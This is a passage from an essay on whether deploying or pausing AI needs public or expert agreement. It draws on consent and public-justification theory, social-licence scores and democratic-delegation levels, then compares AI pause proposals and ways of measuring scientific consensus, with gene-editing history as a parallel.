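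In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), one member of the public would allow a use of AI only if every citizen consented in writing. The same requirement would make it nearly impossible for a city to carry out ordinary public works, such as installing traffic lights.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid paralysis and finds serious practical problems with both. The first is to treat a risk as a violation of people's rights only if it exceeds some threshold. But a one-in-a-million chance of ruin looks negligible for one person, and a system that imposes it on 500 million people could be expected to ruin 500 of them. The second is to permit risks but require compensation for them. A driver would then owe compensation to every pedestrian she passed, and having to work out those debts would stop her from driving.

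It also matters when people judge the risk. An AI handling 10,000 claims might pay claimants five weeks sooner but wrongly reject ten of them, who then lose their homes. Beforehand, each claimant faces a one-in-1,000 chance of eviction, which many might accept for faster payment. Once the harm has happened, the ten evicted people have a far more serious complaint than anyone would have had about waiting five more weeks. Contractualists, who hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about whether to judge it before or after the outcome is known. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging afterwards as a viable option, while acknowledging that this seems to forbid many valuable activities.

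An agreement condition is effectively applied before deployment, when nobody knows who the ten will be. A survey a year later could find them, but they would make up only 0.1% of claimants, too few to matter for any percentage threshold. Even a high level of agreement therefore doesn't settle what the office owes them. Endörfer raises this kind of question about blameless people who suffer severe harm from socially useful risks.

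Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle strict enough to prevent catastrophes without halting progress, and considers whether the losses can be repaired. The office can pay a withheld benefit late, with interest, but it cannot easily give a family back its home, so there is more reason to ask first when a home is at risk. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, insists that the people who impose risks have rights too, so a ban also needs a justification.

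This leaves the narrower premise that only some risks require people's agreement. Ovadya and colleagues say the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects third parties, they cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of asking them. Automated decisions on benefits meet all three conditions, while a tool that helps officials word their emails probably meets none.

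Stone and Mittelstadt likewise ask for fresh authorisation only when software creates a new relation of power, not each time an office with lawful authority buys it. COMPAS, a tool for assessing defendants before trial, created such a relation by giving its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention decisions that had belonged to the state. So in the benefits office, if the vendor chose how many wrongful rejections to accept in return for speed, claimants are under the power of a company that nobody authorised, even if an official signs every draft.

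### When most people say yes

If 75 of 100 claimants agree, the other 25 have not consented, and the 75 can't consent for them, just as three flatmates can't authorize the sale of a fourth's bicycle. Any threshold short of unanimity therefore needs a justification besides consent.

Even the 75 may not have fully consented, because full consent requires being informed and having a reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that either condition holds for many automated systems. People often don't know that a system is being used to judge them, and a person who needs public assistance can't apply to a competitor instead. Poorer people tend to have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-stakes systems, but the argument depends on it most for high-stakes ones.

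No level of agreement can justify violating basic rights. If 95% of claimants voted to let the AI reject members of a small ethnic group, the office would still have no right to do it. A milder version of the problem arises if claimants who need an interpreter lose every vote about how the system communicates. An agreement condition must therefore operate within limits that protect such people regardless of the vote.

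Philosophers have mostly responded to these problems by giving up on actual consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, by Kant's time social contract theorists were asking instead what people have reason to accept. Under the modern principle, a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. John Rawls applied a version of this principle to constitutions, requiring their essentials to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens.

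David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), also requires that power be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, and adds that some refusals don't count. In his example, a flight attendant organises help for the injured after a crash, and a healthy passenger refuses to take instructions. The passenger is wrong to refuse, and is bound to help as if he had agreed.

On these theories, what someone has reason to accept depends on what she would accept with better information and better reasoning, an approach called idealisation. A claimant who votes no because of a false rumour that the office sells her data has not found a reason to reject the system, and likewise a yes from someone who misread the error rate does not justify it. The survey result is therefore evidence of acceptability, and its strength depends on how well people understood the question. Deliberative polls are a rough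 practical version of mild idealisation, and answers can shift a good deal during them, as the poll on AI glasses showed.

Further idealising the people whose agreement counts raises two problems. Critics such as Nicholas Wolterstorff find it patronising to coerce someone because a wiser version of her would have agreed. Companies would also be tempted to rely on idealised agreement, because any of them can claim that sensible people would accept its product, whereas a poll can at least go against the company that commissioned it.

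Hypothetical acceptance also leaves many practical choices open. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of software that predicts reoffending. Reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to avoid releasing one dangerous one, and no widely shared principle settles the number. Counting votes seems most useful for choosing among the options that remain once those that some people have decisive grounds to reject are excluded.

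### One justified objector

Gerald Gaus went furthest in protecting the individual, holding that a rule has authority only if every member of the public, after moderate idealisation, has sufficient reason to endorse it. He considered it authoritarian to impose a rule that fails this test. People's reasons may differ. One claimant might endorse an automated system because it is fast, and another because officials have humiliated her. A yes/no ballot suits this view quite well because voters don't have to give their reasons.

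But as Boettcher (2017) points out in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, one person with a sufficient reason to object can block a law even when the reasons that everyone can share overwhelmingly favour it. The state then does nothing, and Boettcher objects that inaction is not neutral. A state that fails to regulate employment, for instance, may leave workers under pressures that some citizens regard as coercion. Rae's complaint about unanimity is the same, except that it concerns votes rather than justified objections.

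Critics add that under such a standard hardly any law would survive. Gaus's reply is that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to no rule, and so have no sufficient reason to reject it. How much this helps depends on what "no rule" means. Take three claimants:

- Ana ranks sign-off first, then the AI deciding alone, then officials without AI.
- Ben ranks officials without AI first, then sign-off, then the AI deciding alone.
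- Carla ranks the AI deciding alone first, then sign-off, then officials without AI.

All three would rather have any of these options than no benefits office, so every option is acceptable to everyone when compared with having no office. But Ben can defeat both uses of AI, if his reasons are good, when the comparison is with officials working without AI. Someone has to choose the comparison, and for an AI deployment it will usually be the existing office, which favours Ben.

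Boettcher's own principle requires that each reasonable person have reason to endorse a decision "instead of its alternatives". Doing nothing is one of those alternatives, so it loses its automatic advantage. He would also apply the requirement only to society's basic institutions, which people can't avoid and which the state backs with force. In his example, a neighbourhood spends money from a weekly game night on voluntary youth programmes, which aren't illegitimate just because some residents dislike them. A chatbot that people can ignore resembles the game night. Software that every employer in a region uses to screen applicants is much harder to avoid, although private companies run it.

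### What a yes is evidence of

Even well-informed people may agree because they lack options. The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences using the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. People can stop wanting what they no longer expect to get. After ten years of automated decisions, claimants may say they don't care about speaking to an official, because few of them ever have.

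Dependence works differently, since it can produce agreement without changing people's values. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers, a claimant who would much prefer a human decision may still vote for the AI, because the alternative is now a six-month queue. Her vote is rational and sincere, but it is little evidence of whether the office had the right to put her in that position.

Stone and Mittelstadt describe a related effect, embeddedness. As an institution becomes part of daily life, people become less willing to reconsider whether it is legitimate and tend to overlook its misconduct. Automated systems have other advantages with the public, such as appearing objective and being hard to scrutinize because of trade secrecy.

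Rising support could of course also mean that people have learned the system is good. A city could try to separate the explanations by introducing the AI in some districts before others. If people are learning from experience, support should rise more where the system makes fewer mistakes. If they are merely getting used to it, support should rise about as much where it performs badly. Keeping a working human alternative would reduce the effect of dependence, though it costs money. (An AI system can also change opinions by persuading people, which is a problem of manipulation.)

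People's dependence on an AI also complicates withdrawing it. Ovadya and colleagues include large changes to the behaviour of models that many people depend on, economically or emotionally, among the decisions that may call for a democratic process. A claimant who never agreed to the AI may reasonably want a say before the office switches it off.

### The social licence scale

Mining companies have spent decades trying to find out whether the people around a project accept it. They call this acceptance a "social licence to operate", although nobody issues an actual licence. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (2026) explains the term as the extent to which local communities and other stakeholders approve of a project or organisation. This is another name for descriptive legitimacy, and researchers have put more work into measuring it than most advocates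 of agreement conditions have.

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the industry, arranged community attitudes in a pyramid. A community rejects a project it sees as illegitimate, accepts one it sees as legitimate, approves of one it also finds credible, and identifies with one it fully trusts. In *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier (2017) turned this into a score. Over several years he presented agree-disagree statements to stakeholders of mining and infrastructure projects in various countries. He used factor analysis, which identifies statements that people tend to answer alike, to reduce the statements to a consistent set of 12. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) had earlier worked in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States, and their results suggested four factors that managers could address to raise their score.

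The scores' predictive value is less clear. Boutilier validated them against qualitative estimates of each project's licence and against their usefulness in planning how to reduce political risk. Agreement with the qualitative estimates shows that two ways of judging the same attitude give similar results, but not that projects with high scores this year will face fewer blockades next year.

There is better evidence that local support itself matters. State of the Planet (2016), a Columbia University news site, reports research in which investors paid significantly more for mines that were unlikely to face obstacles from stakeholders or politics. A mining executive quoted there described two mines with the same gold, costs and gold price that differed in value "by an order of magnitude" because only one had local support. This evidence concerns the financial value of support, and none of it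 was based on the 12 statements.

Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues (2021), in *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?*, compared 47 published cases from 25 countries. They tested ten conditions, including compensation and consultation, and found that none was necessary for gaining or losing a social licence. One robust combination of conditions for keeping a licence included economic benefits beyond the firm and adequate consultation, but also little media coverage, few protests and no well-defined, enforced property rights.

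Those last conditions give reason to doubt that acceptance amounts to consent. Little coverage and few protests may mean that people are content, but we would also expect them where people can't find out what a company is doing or can't stop it. And because researchers often take protests as a sign that a licence is already missing, citing protests does little to explain why it was lost.

Measuring acceptance is still useful because a low score can lead people to question whether a company is entitled to its power, although a high score can't settle that question. Stone and Mittelstadt note that companies depend on public support, which lets campaigners put pressure on them, as they did on Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour.

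### Handing over the decision

On a rival view, legitimacy comes from a fair and accountable procedure and requires no particular level of support. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about a version based on equal influence. If everyone has the same capacity to affect a decision, those who lose have been overruled by equals. This gives the 25 outvoted claimants a reason to accept the result, which the appeal to consent could not. A survey gives claimants equal influence over the answer, but it falls short of this standard because whoever writes the question and sets the threshold has much more influence than any of them.

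The Democracy Levels framework, the scale that Ovadya and colleagues devised for handing over power, has six levels. In the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Level | What the authority hands over | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The director decides alone |
| 1 | Advice | A claimants' assembly makes recommendations, which the director interprets |
| 2 | A decision that applies by default | The assembly writes the rules, and the director can veto or amend them only by a process or criteria fixed in advance |
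| 3 | A binding decision | The director must carry out the assembly's rules if they are feasible |
| 4 | The power to start the process | A new assembly meets automatically if the error rate passes a limit |
| 5 | Control of the process itself | Democratic bodies decide when and how such assemblies take place |

Ovadya and colleagues rate well-known company projects low. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI model. The company used these principles to train a research model and later used one of them in a deployed model. That arguably took the company from level 0 to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if it had fixed criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles. Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content moderation, reaches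 level 4 for decisions on individual posts but only level 1 for its policy advice, and it was not designed to represent the public.

A survey that automatically lowers an AI's autonomy would rank high on this scale, at about level 4. But the levels grade only the transfer of power. The framework has separate criteria for the quality of a process, including whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate, and whether the process resists manipulation. It also covers whether the authority can bind itself and whether the public accepts the process. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a poor process can lock in a poor decision. A quick opinion poll with an automatic trigger would carry that risk.

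In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business proposes a blunter test: whether engagement changes outcomes. People near planned data centres often report that companies consult them without listening to them. A level 1 process can pass this test, but only when the company chooses to listen.

Abiri expects procedure to help with acceptance too. He wants recognised public bodies to make the rules for AI, in terms local people find credible, with an impartial review for anyone who objects. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler supports part of this, since people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains them. But Abiri doubts that companies can create the authority they lack by imitating courts. He argues that the Oversight Board may improve how Meta moderates speech, but that it doesn't explain why Meta should have that power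 at all.

A fair procedure doesn't guarantee a fair result. An assembly in which everyone has equal influence could still vote to reject the small ethnic group's applications. Proceduralists therefore need basic rights as a limit just as much as defenders of consent do.

### Deploying without agreement

One way to combine the two approaches is to require more agreement as the danger grows. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose consultation for low-risk uses of AI, structured deliberation for medium-risk ones, and shared decision-making with veto rights for high-risk ones. They admit that it is unclear how to identify community representatives and establish their legitimacy. The vetoes would also bring back the bias towards inaction in cases where inaction may be as dangerous as action.

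Both sides can accept some deployments that nobody has voted on. Suppose that after a flood, 40,000 households apply for emergency aid in a week, and the office lets the AI approve small payments by itself while officials review every refusal. A defender of consent can accept this because households get money sooner, mistakes are easy to correct, and Estlund would discount a refusal to let neighbours receive aid. A follower of Gaus can say that everyone has reason to prefer it to the delay. A proceduralist would ask whether the council had authorised such measures beforehand and when they expire.

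Suppose that in an ordinary year, a city council that has never promised to follow a survey holds public hearings and then lets an AI make decisions alone. The elected council publishes its reasons for doing so and provides appeals and a review date. A poll finds 48% support for the deployment. A proceduralist would consider the deployment legitimate and say that opponents can appeal, campaign and vote. Someone who makes majority agreement a condition of legitimacy would have to consider it illegitimate.

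A theorist of public justification would first ask why the others object. If they believe a false rumour, the deployment may be justified to them even though they think it isn't. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement* similarly argues that the correct standard for laws applies even when some citizens don't think a law meets it. If they object because a wrongly rejected claimant would go months without income before anyone hears her appeal, better information won't remove the objection. The council would have to speed up appeals or pay claimants while they wait.

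## Pause clauses in AI governance proposals

Pause clauses cover a whole class of AI work in one country or worldwide, which is much broader than a city council's power to switch off its own benefits software. Useful points of comparison between the clauses are what starts the pause, what ends it, who judges whether it should end, and whether anyone's agreement is among the conditions.

The Future of Life Institute organised two of the best-known proposals, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) and the Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills in the US Congress,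 the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the second written with Representative Greg Casar.

| Proposal | What starts the pause | What ends it | Who judges | Whose agreement counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | The labs stop, or governments make them | Time (at least six months) | Nobody named | The labs', to start it |
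| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A prohibition by an unnamed authority | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Scientists' and the public's |
| Scher and colleagues | A US–China agreement that other states join | Superintelligence can be developed safely | A council of states | The governments' |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Enactment | Laws with listed protections that expressly end it | Congress | Affected communities', for each later data centre |
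| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Enactment | A new department has its staff and its rules | In practice, the department | Nobody's |

### From a deadline to a consensus

The 2023 letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. With a fixed period, nobody has to judge when the pause should end, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. None of the leading labs paused. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he declined to sign the letter but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because critics spent years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI.

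The 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions, but no deadline, for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must hold, either scientists or the public could keep the prohibition in force by withholding support.

The Statement gives no threshold or method of measurement for either condition. It also does not specify which public must agree. The poll published with it covered only Americans, but an effective prohibition would bind everyone.

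The words "will be done" make the scientific condition stricter than it looks, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company racing its rivals would use it. Read literally, the condition would fail because of that doubt, even though computer scientists have no special expertise in corporate behaviour.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition but not the public one, since a system that passed every safety test would still be illegal if people did not want it.

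### Two bills in Congress

The Data Center Moratorium Act would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. The bill defines an AI data centre as a site used to develop or run AI models at scale, or one that draws more than 20 megawatts and has high-power server racks or liquid cooling. Existing centres could still train models, so the pause would slow AI mainly by limiting new computing capacity.

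The moratorium would last until Congress had enacted a long list of protections and expressly ended it. For example, the government would have to review AI products before release, and new data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills. The list also includes an agreement condition that would give communities the power to approve or reject data centres that would affect them.

This is the closest any of the five proposals comes to the benefits office's rule, but communities would vote on individual data centres after the moratorium, not on whether to end it. The bill leaves the later law to define the community, the voting method and the threshold. A plain-language summary of the bill, *Section by Section*, describes the condition differently, as the American people's power to approve or reject data centres "in their local communities". A family just across the district line from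 a data centre would count under the bill's wording but perhaps not under the summary's. Approval covers only construction and upgrades, so a town that agreed to a data centre and then found it unbearably loud could not withdraw its agreement under this clause.

Congress would judge whether it had met its own conditions. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium in a single sentence without enacting any of the protections. But the list of protections would make such a repeal politically awkward, and the requirement of express termination would stop a company from arguing in court that a weaker law had already ended the moratorium.

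The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. This ban would take effect immediately, so the United States would be demanding that other countries have protections, including local approval, that it had not yet adopted itself.

The findings of the March bill quote the Statement on Superintelligence, including its words about public buy-in. The September bill does not include a public buy-in condition. Sanders and Casar's plan, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI. The ban is permanent, so superintelligence would remain illegal until Congress changed the law, even if every scientist and citizen came to favour it.

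The pause in Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions are much easier to observe than a consensus, but they also give whoever runs the department control over the pause. A president could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and issuing short, permissive rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty. A board of AI experts would advise the department but not make its decisions, and the public would have a say only through elections.

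The end of the pause might also allow fewer systems than it seems to, because the bill separately bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can automate such research. If so, the most advanced existing models would stay illegal after the department had opened and published its rules.

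The proposals also differ in what they ban. The Statement covers AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The summary of the September bill also covers AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, a level that developers would reach much sooner. Stan reports that the bill itself refers to beating human performance in most domains or tasks, which is a threshold between the other two.

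Neither bill has become law. In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and nine cosponsors introduced a companion to the data centre bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to two committees. All unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders will try again that month with a Senate majority behind him, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). The midterm results may help him, since voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

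A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that this should not go unchecked until people have better control of the situation. A law worded that way would leave unclear when the pause ended.

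### Agreement among governments and developers

Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a practical version of the prohibition in the Statement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

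The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want changes to require only a few parties' approval so that the rules can adapt quickly, but they also want every country to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up.

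This account of how the halt ends includes nothing equivalent to "public buy-in." Two governments would decide, and they answer to their own citizens to very different degrees. People in Nigeria or Brazil would live under the decisions of a council on which their countries initially had no seat. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting geopolitical reality, which explains why it might work but gives those people no reason to accept it.

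For AI companies, a pause depends on agreement with one another. Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) looks to agreement among developers, and the data centre bill quotes similar remarks by company leaders. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

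Offers like these require agreement to start a pause, whereas the Statement requires agreement to end one. Under the Statement, superintelligence would stay banned while people disagree. If each developer will pause only when all the others do, development continues until they all agree, so a single company can prevent a pause by refusing. People outside the industry can't change that by agreeing among themselves.

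### Ball's objections

The best-known criticism of the 2025 Statement came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House earlier that year. As Mowshowitz relays it, Ball argued that somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless the whole world coordinates to prevent it. Such coordination would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, which he considers a terrible outcome. On this view, people sign the Statement because it leaves out enforcement, and any workable version "would not feel nice to sign".

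The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of values can be useful because it lets people see how many others share their concern, and that detailed plans can follow. He also questioned Ball's picture of enforcement and asked why even enforcement of that kind would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute compared the Statement to early calls to ban child labour, whose supporters were right although they had not yet defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

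Mowshowitz objects that Ball leaves only two choices, a race or a world government, and treats anyone who opposes the race as endorsing world government. Another participant in the exchange points out that countries routinely ban unsafe technologies without centralising power.

The MIRI treaty is a good test of this dispute because it specifies the enforcement that the Statement omits. It partly supports Ball, since it would give inspectors continuing access to chips, have intelligence agencies search for hidden ones, and legally limit research into algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that it creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. But there would be some check on this power, at least between the two leading states, because each would independently verify the other's compliance. Smaller countries would have much less protection.

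Ball also objected to the condition for lifting the prohibition, which he paraphrased as "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, but he did not see how existing research could proceed under this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

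The Statement requires a consensus rather than a proof. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. Requiring only a consensus makes the condition easier to meet but doesn't fully answer Ball, because researchers would still have to learn how a superintelligence behaves before they were allowed to build one. They could experiment on weaker systems if the results carried over, but Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, experiments on weaker systems can never fully justify lifting the prohibition. Otherwise, a clause requiring a separate consensus for each step up in capability would meet most of Ball's concern.

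Mowshowitz also argued that the Statement would barely affect AI development for several years, because its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within that time. That argument has become weaker. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If a company's ordinary research speeds itself up in this way, the company may have no separate superintelligence project for a regulator to prohibit.

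### Would any earlier technology have passed?

One reader of Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Because so many inventions have set off moral panics, the reader saw the conditions as an excuse to stop AI more or less forever.

Most inventions probably didn't need public support and a consensus on safety before they were deployed. Nobody polled the public before building cars, and early cars could hardly have earned a consensus on safety, but societies could correct their mistakes by adding seat belts and speed limits. This history doesn't show that requiring such agreement would be wrong for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think a mistake could be final. People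 who regard superintelligence as one more technology will find the history much more persuasive than people who share that fear.

Some research has met similar conditions on a small scale. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions that allowed most of the work to resume, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT planned some of the experiments, then imposed its own pause. It appointed a review board of local residents, who recommended in early 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

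Within three years, both scientists and a local public had agreed to specific experiments under specific containment rules. This is far easier than agreeing that a whole technology will be safe.

Public acceptance also tends to follow use. People came to accept mobile phones by owning them, and many who disliked the idea of test-tube babies changed their minds after healthy ones were born. If developing superintelligence were prohibited, people could not come to accept it this way. Their support would have to rest on their experience of weaker AI and their trust in the experts, so whether the scientific condition was met would influence whether the public one was.

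### How to measure a scientific consensus

The most direct way to find out whether scientists agree is to ask many of them. The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues showed in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (2024) that this is practical. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond, on a five-point scale, to one statement, that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Colleagues at each institution emailed the survey, which took about ten seconds, and 6,807 people answered. The team designed the method to be repeated, so it could track opinion over time.

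In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers had already proposed treating a claim as established if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. With 6,807 answers, the sampling error at 95% agreement is only about half a percentage point. Non-response is a bigger problem, because only about a third of the invited scientists answered, so 95% of respondents would be only 32% of everyone invited. On COVID-19, the scientists who didn't answer probably think much the same as those who did. In a survey on superintelligence, the non-respondents might include people who find the question silly and people whose employers would dislike their answer.

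Choosing the statement is harder. COVID-19 already existed and scientists had studied its cause directly, whereas "Superintelligence will be developed safely" is a forecast about something nobody has built, by methods nobody has specified. A usable survey would have to name a particular method and a particular test, as in "It is beyond reasonable doubt that a system that passes these tests will accept being shut down."

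Surveys of AI experts have mostly asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A condition requiring 95% of experts to put this chance below 1% would not have been met, because at most 62% of respondents could have done so even on the most favourable wording.

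Experts can agree on a probability without agreeing that something is safe. If they all put the chance of extinction at 10%, they would agree perfectly, but that estimate would be a strong reason not to proceed. A pause clause therefore has to specify both how many experts must agree and what level of risk they must agree on.

The result will also depend on who counts as an expert. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a standard argument in AI safety that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources. A survey of machine-learning researchers would therefore include many who had never heard one of the main arguments for the danger.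 A survey of safety specialists would have the opposite bias, since many chose the field because they were already worried.

One remedy is to require agreement within each group, as with claimants from opposed camps. Suppose 600 of 1,000 experts work for AI companies and 97% of them consider a method safe, while only 60% of the other 400 do. Overall agreement is 82%, which many people would call broad, but a rule requiring 80% in each group would rightly reject the method. Experts could also be grouped by country, as the proposal to survey American and Chinese experts on frontier AI suggests.

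Experts' views on the risk can also differ from their views on the pause. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70% of respondents opposed halting research on human-level AI until full safety and control mechanisms existed. People who already oppose a pause might be quick to declare its conditions met, which is a reason to ask them about specific evidence rather than whether the pause should end.

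A panel could weigh that evidence more carefully than respondents to a ten-second survey. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rates agreement as low, medium or high. The separate ratings distinguish a well-tested claim from one that everybody merely assumes. A pause clause could require both robust evidence and high agreement, and use a large survey to check whether people outside the panel share its view. Governments would fight over who sat on the panel, but they would at least do so openly.

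### "Broad societal consensus" on gene editing

Biologists have already tried a clause much like the one in the Statement. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. Its organising committee judged it irresponsible to use germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a child's descendants can inherit, in patients until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". This condition was easier to meet than one requiring consensus about the whole technology. But the committee did not define consensus or say who would judge whether it had been reached.

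Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who had served on the committee, addressed the missing definition in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017). She defended the requirement and treated consensus as something a society builds through discussion, not as a share of votes. The US National Academies dropped the consensus requirement in a report the same year, concluding that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions that included continuing public participation.

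In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison under ordinary medical law, for practising medicine illegally. The consensus condition played no part in the sentence.

He could even have claimed some public support. A Sun Yat-sen University survey of about 4,700 people in China, published shortly before the announcement, found that more than 60% favoured legalising edited children if the aim was to treat or prevent disease. In the United States, the Pew Research Center had found that 72% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, and 60% to reduce the risk of one later in life. If "broad societal consensus" had meant a 60% majority in a poll,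 supporters of germline editing could have argued that disease prevention already met the condition. The scientists who condemned He clearly meant more than a poll majority, but they had never agreed on how much more.

He Jiankui made his announcement on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong. The summit's organisers called his work irresponsible, but they also set out what might make germline editing acceptable in future. Their criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but not consensus.

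Eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Baylis and the geneticist Eric Lander, tried to restore the condition in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019). They proposed that all countries rule out clinical use for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a specific use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, evaluated the plan openly and found broad societal consensus among its own people. National authorities would judge whether that consensus existed. The proposal improved on 2015 by specifying whose agreement counted and who would decide, but it set no threshold for consensus and left the decision to governments that might want to go ahead.

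Official bodies did not adopt the proposal. In 2020, an international commission of scientific academies recommended "extensive societal dialogue", which a country can hold without reaching agreement. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, called germline editing "unacceptable at this time". Their minimum conditions for its use were reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight. Over eight years, the requirement had weakened from consensus to discussion, without anyone measuring whether a consensus existed.

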